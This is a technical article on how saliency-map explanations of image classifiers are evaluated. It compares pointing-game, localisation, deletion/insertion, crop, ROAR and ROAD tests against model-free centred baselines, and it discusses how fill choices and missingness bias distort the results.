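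Guided backpropagation beat the centre control here by 7.5 points, even though its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. A method can beat this control just by outlining whatever is in the picture.

### The photographs matter as much as the method

The centre control scores higher on some datasets than on others. Cole and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, CUB and iNatLoc500, a new dataset of animal photographs for which they checked every test box by hand. All the figures measure box overlap, and CAM used the same type of network throughout.

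| Photographs | Centre control | CAM | CAM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 56.8 | 63.0 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 53.4 | 63.7 | 10.3 |
| iNatLoc500 (animals) | 42.8 | 60.2 | 17.4 |

CAM scored lowest on iNatLoc500, but its lead over the centred-blob control was largest there, at nearly three times its lead on CUB. A score of 60 on one collection can therefore be better evidence than 63 on another.

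The control scored 48.9 on ImageNet in the journal version of Choe and colleagues' study and 53.4 in Cole and colleagues' study, although both used the same metric. The blob's width may explain the difference, since it determines which box sizes the software can try. CAM scored 63.7 with this network in both studies, so it beat the control by 14.8 points in the first and 10.3 in the second. For a weaker method, this gap can determine whether it beats the control. GC-Net, which predicts a rectangle or an ellipse around the object, averaged 52.5 on ImageNet, which is above the first control score and below the second.

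### Ties in the pointing game

In the pointing game, a map may have more than one highest point. Quantus, a software library for evaluating saliency maps, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies inside the object. Under this rule, a map with the same value everywhere would score 100%.

*Playing the Network Backward* measured how much the rule matters for real methods. LIME and KernelSHAP divide an image into regions, about 80 in this case, and estimate each region's contribution by removing many combinations of regions. Every pixel in a region gets the same value, so the highest "point" of a KernelSHAP map was typically a region of about 1,000 pixels, or 2% of the image, and only one of those pixels had to touch the object. Most gradient-based maps have a single highest pixel.

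The study scored the same maps in two further ways. One was to draw a single pixel at random from the tied ones. The other was to average every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels before looking for the highest point, so that all maps had the same resolution. These are the results for one network, a vision transformer, on 565 photographs:

| Method | Any tied pixel counts | One tied pixel at random | Same 16 × 16 cells |
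|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 96.1% | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| LIME | 89.7% | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| LRP-γ | 87.3% | 87.3% | 96.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 70.6% | 70.6% | 83.5% |

Under the original rule, KernelSHAP beat LRP-γ, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, by almost nine points. It lost by four points when a single pixel had to count, and by more than six at equal resolution. LRP-γ and SmoothGrad gained from the averaging, probably because it stops one stray bright pixel from deciding the result. The effect was even larger on another network, VGG-16, where LRP-γ rose from 69.2% to 90.8% and Grad-CAM's lead over it shrank from 14 points to about one.

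The same rule applies to control maps. A blob that fades from the centre has at most a few pixels tied for the highest value, whereas a uniform centred box has thousands. Quantus would count a hit if any part of the box touched the object, so the two controls would get very different scores even though both only mark the middle. Researchers should therefore give the control and the saliency map the same resolution and treat ties in the same way.

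### Small targets in medical scans

Coarse maps have the opposite problem when the target is small. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM scored 89.0% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC photographs but 19.9% on brain tumour scans, mostly because the tumours are smaller targets. A random point would hit about 44% of the objects in the photographs and 3% of the tumours, so Grad-CAM did about twice as well as chance on the photographs and six times as well on the scans.

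Part of the remaining difficulty is geometric. When software enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the image, the map's highest point falls at the centre of a grid cell. A tumour narrower than a cell can lie between two cell centres, and then no map from that grid can score a hit, even if the method has identified the right area. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a target's alignment with the grid stops mattering only when the target spans about two cells in each direction, or four in all.

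Grad-CAM hit 1.3% of the pituitary tumours, which are smaller than one grid cell on average, while random points would hit 1.4%. The study's own method hit 7.3% with the same coarse grid and 27.7% when it added a layer with 30 × 30 cells. A low score on small targets may therefore depend more on the grid than on whether the method found the right evidence.

Chance and lift both compare a method with a map that favours no position, which is too easy to beat when an organ is always in the same place. Pituitary tumours grow from one small gland, so their position varies little between scans taken from the same direction. An average of the training annotations could score well on them without any model. On chest X-rays, such an average matched or beat seven of the eight methods that Arun and colleagues tested. It would be a much weaker baseline for tumours that can grow almost anywhere in the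 brain. Reporting this baseline for each type of tumour would help to show how much a map gets from the scan and how much anyone could guess from anatomy.

### When the evidence lies outside the object

All of these scores count evidence outside the object as an error, even if the model really uses it. Choe and colleagues show that this can make a perfect score impossible. Imagine a classifier that has learned exactly how strongly each kind of image patch indicates a duck, and a map that reports those strengths faithfully. The ratio that matters is

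$$\alpha = \frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})}$$

Suppose 70% of the water patches in a collection come from duck photographs, but only 60% of the webbed-feet patches do, and the rest show geese. Then $\alpha$ is below 1 and the map gives water a higher value than feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so the map can't outline the duck even though it correctly describes the classifier. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of water without ducks, which would improve localisation by changing what the classifier learns.

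Something similar may have happened when Cole and colleagues trained classifiers to sort the iNatLoc500 animals into groups of different breadth. CAM located the animals better with moderately broad groups than with individual species. With the broadest groups, classification was excellent but localisation got worse, and the maps broke into many pieces. Cole and colleagues suspect that these classifiers relied on general features of the scene, such as whether it showed land or water. If so, the maps scored badly because they correctly highlighted those features instead of the animals.

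Choosing a method's settings by localisation can therefore make its maps less faithful. *Playing the Network Backward* tuned a new relative of layer-wise relevance propagation once for localisation and once for removal tests. With the localisation settings, 71% of the map's weight fell inside the object, compared with 55% with the removal settings. But removing pixels in the order given by the better-localised map lowered the class score more slowly. Removal tests also have flaws, so this doesn't prove that the sharper map was less faithful, but according to the paper, sharpening a map can discard evidence that the network uses from outside the object.

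The objection that a model may rely on context is a good reason not to rank methods by localisation alone. But the position of the context also varies between photographs, so this objection doesn't justify maps that mark the same place in every one. Water may be under the boat in one photograph and behind it in another, and a faithful map of a model that relies on water has to mark it wherever it is. If a method scores no better than the centred blob, and shuffling its maps among the photographs doesn't lower its score, the model's use of context is unlikely to explain that score.

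There are exceptions, because some evidence does stay in one place. For the model that relied on the source tag in the horse pictures, a faithful map would highlight the same corner in every picture with the tag, but it should not highlight that corner when the tag is missing.

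## Removing or keeping the highlighted region

A removal test compares a saliency map with the model's output, whereas localisation scores compare it with the object in the picture. If a model recognises boats by the water, covering the water should lower its score for "boat", so a map that marks the water does well. The test also needs no annotations.

### The removal test, step by step

A removal test turns the map into a ranking and works down it:

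1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by the map's values, highest first.
2. Record the model's output for the chosen class on the intact image.
3. Replace the top-ranked region with a fill and record the output again.
4. Replace the next region too, keeping the earlier ones covered, and continue for $L$ steps.
5. Summarise the curve in one number and average it over many images.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) as the summary:

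$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $f$ is the output for the class, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. AOPC is the average drop in output, and it is large when the output falls early. The saliency map affects AOPC only through the order in which it ranks the regions, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states explicitly.

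Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections, while the plain gradient did worse than a random order on one of them. The methods' lead over random order was smaller for photographs of scenes than for photographs of objects. Samek and colleagues attribute this to cluttered scenes containing evidence almost everywhere, so a small lead may be due more to the pictures than to the map.

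Other papers have varied how pixels are removed and what is measured. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) removed the top 5% of pixels at once and recorded the drop in confidence, which tests the highlighted region but not the ranking of pixels within it. *EvalAttAI* (2023) removed pixels in steps of 5% and tracked the classifier's accuracy instead of its confidence.

Researchers can also start from the bottom of the ranking, with the least relevant features first. With a good map, the output should then stay almost unchanged for as long as possible, so a low AOPC is better. If the map has negative values, the researcher must decide whether "least relevant" means most negative or closest to zero. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first orders can rank the same methods in opposite ways.

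### Four patches

Suppose an image has four patches, and the model's output is

$$f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.15c + 0.05d$$

where each letter is 1 while its patch is visible and 0 once the patch is gone. Suppose also that $b$ lies nearest the middle of the image, followed by $a$, $c$ and $d$, so the centre control removes them in that order.

| Order of removal | Drop after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
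|---|---|---|
| Correct: a, b, c, d | 0, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95, 1 | 0.65 |
| Centre control: b, a, c, d | 0, 0.30, 0.80, 0.95, 1 | 0.61 |
| Random, on average | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0.50 |
| Reverse: d, c, b, a | 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 1 | 0.35 |

Every order here scores between 0.35 and 0.65. The centre control does not use the model, yet its score is almost three quarters of the way from the random average to the best possible score. Only three of the 24 possible orders score higher.

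Suppose a saliency method ranks the patches a, d, b, c. It scores 0.58, which is better than 0.50 but worse than 0.61. Unlike the centre control, it puts the most important patch first. After one removal, it leads the centre control by 0.25 to 0.15, but after two, it trails by 0.35 to 0.37. The number of removals can therefore change which map scores higher, so researchers should either fix it in advance or show the whole curve.

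### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two related scores that are now common. For deletion, they remove pixels in order of saliency, highest first, until none are left, then plot the class probability against the fraction removed and measure the area under the curve. A small area is good. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

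Deletion measures nearly the same thing as AOPC, except that lower scores are better. If we take the average output over the five steps as the area, the correct order in the four-patch example has a deletion area of 0.35, and the centre control has 0.39. Each area equals the starting output, which is 1 here, minus the AOPC. Unlike AOPC, the deletion area isn't measured relative to the starting output, so a model that initially gives the right class a probability of only 0.3 will usually produce a small area, even if the map is poor.

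This may explain an odd pattern in Petsiuk and colleagues' results. They tested four saliency methods on ResNet-50 and the less accurate VGG-16. All four had better insertion areas on ResNet-50 but better deletion areas on VGG-16. Their own method, for example, had deletion areas of 0.108 on ResNet-50 and 0.098 on VGG-16. The VGG-16 maps may have been no better, since the deletion curve starts lower for a less confident network. Deletion areas are only comparable between maps for the same model and images.

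Insertion is also less new than it looks, because restoring the most relevant pixels first produces the same images as removing the least relevant pixels first, in reverse order, if the fill is the same. A random order should have the same average area under the curve in both tests, because both pass through images with a random subset of pixels visible.

### Necessary, sufficient or both

Deletion mainly tests whether a region is necessary, meaning that the output falls without it, while insertion mainly tests whether the region alone is sufficient for a high output. The two tests agree in the four-patch example, where removing $a$ lowers the output by 0.5 and keeping only $a$ gives an output of 0.5.

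In real images, the smallest region that is enough for a classification can differ a lot from the smallest region whose removal prevents it. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows this with a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region contained parts of one seal's face, and with that alone the classifier was more than 90% confident of "seal". The smallest region whose removal prevented a confident answer was much larger, because it had to cover the evidence from the other seals too. Two saliency maps could each mark a different one of these regions, and both would be correct.

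In the simplest version of this problem, a model outputs $\max(a, b)$, so either patch is enough and $c$ and $d$ have no effect. Removing only $a$ or only $b$ leaves the output unchanged because the other is still there. A test that removes one patch at a time therefore gives all four patches a score of zero, even though the model uses $a$ and $b$. Occlusion maps fail in the same way when each occluding patch covers only one piece of the evidence.

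Removing patches cumulatively helps, because the output falls once both $a$ and $b$ are gone. But the scores are still misleading:

| Order | AOPC (removal) | Average output (insertion) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| c, a, b, d | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Random, on average | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| a, c, d, b | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last order starts with a patch that is enough by itself, yet it has the lowest possible AOPC, half that of an order that starts with the useless patch $c$. The last order gets the maximum insertion score because the output jumps to 1 as soon as $a$ appears. The first order gets the same score, so insertion doesn't show that the last order ranks the equally useful patch $b$ at the bottom.

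Insertion has trouble with the opposite case, $\min(a, b)$, in which the output depends on both patches being present. Removing either patch takes the output to zero, but showing only one leaves it at zero. A network can contain both kinds of dependence, so reporting deletion and insertion together is more informative than reporting either alone.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, build sufficiency into the model. One network selects which parts of the image to keep, noise replaces the rest, and a classifier learns to recognise both the masked and the intact images. On a masked image, the classifier has only the kept region and the noise to work with. But it may still use the other parts when given the whole image. The mask also doesn't explain a classifier already trained in the usual way.

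### The crop test

Dabkowski and Gal devised a sufficiency test that avoids the fill altogether. They draw the tightest rectangle around everything the map marks, crop the image to it, stretch the crop to the classifier's usual input size, and record the probability $p$ of the class. If the crop takes up a fraction $A$ of the image, its score is

$$s = \log\big(\max(A, 0.05)\big) - \log(p)$$

A lower score is better. Halving the area improves the score as much as doubling the probability. Areas below 5% of the image are counted as 5%, which stops tiny crops from dominating the score.

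Their paper was also an early one to use a fixed centred box, covering half the image, as a comparison. They scored the box on ImageNet photographs with the classifier GoogLeNet, alongside two existing saliency methods and their own masking model, a network trained to mark the evidence for a given class.

| Region | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated boxes | 0% | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 36.9% | 0.318 |
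| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Centred box | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |

The centred box beat the whole image by 0.721. Halving the area accounts for 0.693 of that, the natural logarithm of 2. The remaining 0.028 comes from the classifier's slightly higher confidence on the crop than on the full photograph. Removing the outer half of the picture therefore did not reduce confidence on average, which makes the centred box a much more demanding baseline than the whole image.

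All three saliency methods still beat the box baseline, which is evidence that they adapted to the individual photographs. However, Dabkowski and Gal tried only one size of box, and a smaller one might have scored better. The masking model also had an advantage, because its training rewarded small regions from which the classifier could still recognise the class, which is nearly what the crop test measures.

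Three years later the centred box did much better. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, used the crop test to compare many versions of such masking models for another classifier, ResNet-50. They trained most versions to find a region that lets the classifier recognise the class (sufficiency) and whose removal leaves it unsure (necessity). The table shows two of the versions trained for a fixed classifier, tested on 50,000 photographs held out from the training set.

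| Region | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Centred box, half the image | 68.1% | −0.09 |
| Masking model, gaps filled by a neural network during training | 39.6% | −0.03 |
| Masking model, no filling | 35.7% | 0.07 |
| Whole image | 50.9% | 0.44 |

The centred box had the best crop score of the four but the worst localisation error. Taking the size bonus out of the scores shows that the typical probability of the right class (the geometric mean) fell from about 64% on the whole image to about 55% on the centred crop. The bonus for halving the area more than made up for this loss.

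It is hard to say why the box lost in 2017 and won in 2020, because the classifiers and photographs were different, and Phang and colleagues' models were not given the class to explain, while Dabkowski and Gal's were. A crop score below that of the whole image is weak evidence for a map, because a box drawn without any model can achieve it. Reporting the area and the probability separately would show how much of an improvement came from each.

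### When random deletion is the only comparison

Many removal tests have no centred comparison. Samek and colleagues compared their methods only with a random order, and *EvalAttAI* used random noise. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) did the same in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, a study of a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. They wanted to know whether the network relied on the hand or the background, and scored two kinds of map on 200 photographs. One was Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently.

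| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Ahmed and Syfullah concluded that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. Grad-CAM clearly beat random deletion, but there are at least three possible reasons. It may have found the evidence in each photograph. It may have benefited from the framing, because the photographers pointed their phones at the hand and the team discarded pictures that cut off the hand. Or the shape of the holes may have mattered, since Grad-CAM removes a compact region while random deletion removes single pixels scattered across the image.

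A centred blob would help distinguish these explanations because it also removes a compact region and, in photographs framed like this, would probably cover much of the hand. If the blob's deletion area were 0.15, Grad-CAM would keep about half its lead. If it were 0.08, the deletion result would give no reason to prefer Grad-CAM to a blob that is the same for every photograph.

A tie would mean that the test had failed to show that Grad-CAM finds the hand in individual pictures. The network might still use the hand, since the blob would remove it too. Ahmed and Syfullah do have some other evidence that Grad-CAM finds the hand. In the eight photographs they show, the map peaks on the fingers, even in front of brightly coloured lockers and a whiteboard covered in writing. Eight pictures are too few to settle the matter, but scoring a centred blob on the same 200 photographs would take little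 extra work.

Ahmed and Syfullah describe a blurred fill for both deletion and insertion. With the same fill, the random baseline should have about the same area in both tests, but its areas are 0.211 and 0.605. The tests probably differed in fill or some other detail, and the insertion result can't simply count as confirmation of the deletion result until that difference is clear.

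## What to put in place of the removed pixels

A convolutional network needs a number for every pixel, and every number is a colour, so a removal test has to fill the removed pixels with some colour. A network trained on photographs in which dark shapes meant something can treat a black fill as part of the picture, even though a person sees it as blank. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of a photograph of a flatworm. Depending on which patches they covered, ResNet-50 classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", apparently based on the pattern of black squares.

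A fill can itself favour a class. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave a classifier images that contained only the fill. A neutral fill would produce nearly equal scores for all classes, but with most of the fills they tried, the classifier confidently predicted a single class.

### What each fill does

| Fill | What it removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
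| Black | Colour and texture | Anything already black | Dark shapes with hard edges |
| Mean colour | Colour and texture | Anything close to the mean | Flat patches with hard edges |
| Blur | Fine detail | Overall colour and large shapes | Out-of-focus patches |
| Noise | Colour and texture, if it replaces the pixels | The original pixels, if it is only added to them | Grainy texture |
| Inpainting | Usually the object | Whatever a generator can guess from the surroundings | Invented content |
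| Pixels from a paired image | Whatever differs between the two images | Whatever they share | The second image's content |
| Dropping patches (vision transformers) | Whole patches | The positions of the gaps | No colours, but an unusually small set of patches |

The mean colour is a typical value, but few photographs contain a perfectly flat square of it. Software often subtracts the mean before the image reaches the network, so a fill described as "zero" in a paper may be the mean colour instead of black.

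Blur keeps the image closer to a normal photograph but removes less. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the class of images that they had blurred completely. Noise can remove more, provided that it replaces the original pixels. Formby and colleagues match it to the mean and standard deviation of each image $x$:

$$n = \text{mean}(x) + \text{SD}(x)\, g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

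This preserves the overall brightness and contrast but turns the masked region into static. Their classifier was trained on images with such static, but ordinary classifiers are not.

Inpainting produces the most natural-looking images, but it can restore the evidence the test removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, and the inpainting model paints more snow in its place. The classifier's output doesn't fall, so the map gets a bad score. When the test reaches the dog, the inpainting model replaces it with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky".

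A paired image, such as a photograph of the same scene without the boat, can supply the replacement pixels. These pixels can't show whether the model relies on the water, because both pictures contain it. If no such photograph exists, a generative model can produce the paired image. *GANMEX* (2020) generates a counterpart of the image from another class and uses it in occlusion maps, which then show the evidence for one class over the other.

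Vision transformers don't need a fill at all. They cut the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and each patch gathers information from the others through a weighted average called attention. If $s_{ij}$ measures how strongly patch $i$ attends to patch $j$, and $m_j$ is 0 for removed patches and 1 for the rest, the weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{s_{ik}}}$$

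A removed patch gets a weight of zero, so no substitute colour enters the calculation. But the other patches keep their positions, so the network could in principle detect where the gaps are.

### Black on black

The simplest failure occurs when the fill equals the pixels it replaces. Suppose a model takes two pixels with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and computes the score $S = 2 + x_1 - 2x_2$. The score is highest when the first pixel is white and the second is black. In one image, $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the score is 2.9.

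| Fill | Drop after replacing the bright pixel | Drop after replacing the dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| White (1) | −0.1 | 2.0 |

The dark pixel appears irrelevant when the fill is black, because the test replaces black with black, but it is the more important of the two pixels when the fill is grey.

Replacing removed pixels with black is especially likely to leave some of them unchanged in medical scans, because so much of the picture is already black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out patches of brain scans regardless of their original values, including some that were already black. In such a test, removing half of the patches may change much less than half of the picture.

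### Holes the network has never seen

The output can also fall because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 0.9 for "boat". A black square over the boat lowers this to 0.3, and the same square over empty sky lowers it to 0.4. If the effect of the square itself and the effect of hiding the boat add up, the square accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 drop and hiding the boat for only 0.1. If the test covered only the boat, the full 0.6 would count in the map's favour.

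Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

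where $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of masked images. If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. A value of zero doesn't guarantee that masking is harmless, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

This bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of a ResNet-50's input images according to four maps: the network's own LIME map, the LIME map of another ResNet-50, the LIME map of a vision transformer, and a random map. All four changed the network's predictions at about the same rate. The presence of black regions affected the predictions more than their position did, so the test could not distinguish the network's own map from a random one.

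### An outline that gives away the class

The shape or position of the hole left by the removed pixels may carry information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, so the hole appears on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A network trained on the altered images can learn to infer the class from the hole's position. Its accuracy then stays high, which wrongly suggests that the map missed the evidence.

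They describe the effect with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the outline of the removed region and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurately any network can classify the altered images. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the outline. The third cancels the second only if the altered image doesn't reveal the outline. In the left–right example, the surviving pixels hold no information about the class and the outline holds one bit. With a black fill the outline is visible, so the third term is zero and the altered image still fully identifies the class.

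Rong and colleagues also measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on only the black-and-white masks, with no picture content. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the best-performing type of map, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

A network that hasn't been retrained on altered images has had no chance to learn such a code, but it may still recognise the shape of the removed region. For example, blacking out exactly the pixels that make up a bird leaves a silhouette of the bird.

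### When the fill suits the method

A fill can also favour saliency methods that make the same assumption. In a linear model, replacing pixel $i$ with the fill value $r_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

Integrated gradients with $r$ as its reference input gives pixel $i$ exactly this number, because the gradient is $w_i$ along the whole line. A test therefore agrees perfectly with integrated gradients when the fill and the reference image are the same colour, whether black or grey. In the two-pixel example with black, the dark pixel comes out as irrelevant in both. This agreement is not evidence that they are right, because both measure only what happens when pixels turn black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) also connects the choice of reference input to the question of what it means for a feature to be missing.

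Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (the method of Petsiuk and colleagues) all get the best possible deletion score on a linear model when removed pixels are set to zero. They also consider a test that adds random noise to each pixel. The average change in the model's score then depends only on the pixel's weight $w_i$, and they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both return the weights, become the best methods. This conclusion has the wrong sign, because the noise they define lies between 0 and 1. Adding it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so the score falls fastest in the reverse order. Their broader point still holds, since the best order depends on the brightness of the pixels under a zero fill but not under this noise.

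### Retraining after removal

An early remedy was to train a network on images that already had pixels removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this method, called "remove and retrain" or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They remove the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest from every training and test image, fill the gaps with the mean colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If the map ranks the most informative pixels highest, the new network should do badly.

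Their case for retraining is strong. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, an existing ResNet-50 was right only 0.5% of the time. A network trained on such images reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% for one trained on intact images. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, so the first network failed mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

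Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 versions of saliency maps on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each version and level of removal. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing random pixels, on every collection and at every level from 10% to 90%. They did no better than an edge map, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

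The treatment of negative values may partly explain the poor result. Squaring the three basic maps, without averaging, raised them slightly above random. Ranking pixels by signed value puts strong evidence against the class at the bottom, while squaring moves it to the top.

A more basic objection is that ROAR no longer tests the original model. *GANMEX* says the result indicates how well a method finds key features of the dataset, and Jain and colleagues note that conclusions about the retrained network may not hold for the original. For the model that recognises boats by the water, a faithful map marks the water. ROAR removes it, but the retrained network can learn to recognise the hull instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

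Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ and that redundant evidence can hide a drop. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. To validate ROAR, they used artificial data with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and only the first four features depend on $z$, because the other twelve entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are zero. They tested a ranking that put the other twelve features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as features were removed in that order, which they regard as a false alarm. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve were gone.

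But the original model does use those twelve features. All 16 share the large noise term $\mathbf{d}\eta$, and a least-squares model uses the twelve to help cancel it. Removing them therefore damages that model, while a retrained one can still predict the label from the other four. The example shows that ROAR finds the features that carry information about the label. A researcher who wants to know what the original model depends on may prefer the test without retraining, provided that the fill doesn't distort the result.

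### Hiding the outline

Retraining also makes the leak through the outline worse, because the new network can learn to exploit it. Rong and colleagues therefore designed a fill that makes the outline hard to see. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

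If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the removed pixel is set to their weighted average, 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on each other and the software solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages. As a check, a small network was trained to identify the filled-in pixels. It made almost no mistakes when they were filled with the mean colour, but many more with this method.

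The new fill changed the ranking of eight maps on CIFAR-10, which were variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Neighbour average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
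| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

In the retraining test, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients had been the worst of the four variants when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new fill, it was the best in both orders. Retraining now made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds for one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

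Agreement between the tests suggests that the outline caused much of the earlier disagreement, though it doesn't prove that the tests are right. The averaging also can't remove evidence that extends beyond the removed pixels. If the model relies on snow and the map marks only part of it, the fill will be white like the snow around it.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD, and reports that its method scored best on three ImageNet classifiers, with very little variation over three random seeds. The seeds controlled only the noise in the fill and the order of removal, so the small variation is not evidence that the method would still score best with a different fill.

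### Compact holes

Both ROAR and ROAD reward maps that remove compact regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two controls on the bird photographs of CUB, one removing random scattered pixels and the other a single random rectangle. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
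| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

In ROAR, lower accuracy indicates a better map, so the rectangle wins easily without using the model. A network can guess missing pixels from their neighbours if they are scattered, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird. Beating a random baseline is therefore weak evidence for a map if the random pixels are scattered and the map's are clustered. This may explain some of the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, which Hooker and colleagues saw removing whole objects.

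Song and colleagues also blurred real saliency maps without using the model or the image. This improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps made them perform as well as Grad-CAM's on ROAR. Song and colleagues argue that since blurring can't add information about the model, a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative map.

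That is correct, but a map can become more accurate without gaining information. Reversing an upside-down ranking makes it more accurate, and averaging neighbouring values can do the same by reducing the noise in a speckled map. So the blurring results alone don't prove that the tests are at fault. The rectangle is better evidence for ROAR's bias, because it contained no information about the model.

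### Dropping patches from a transformer

Jain and colleagues avoided retraining by dropping patches from the input to a vision transformer. They removed 16 × 16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and leaving them out entirely for the transformer. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. The transformer's prediction often stayed the same, and when it changed, it was usually to a related class.

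The removal test also worked again. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when patches were removed according to its own LIME map, and next fastest with the map of a second transformer of the same design. The ResNet's map and the random one had little effect. Retraining with half of the patches missing barely changed the transformer's behaviour, so researchers could test the original model without retraining it.

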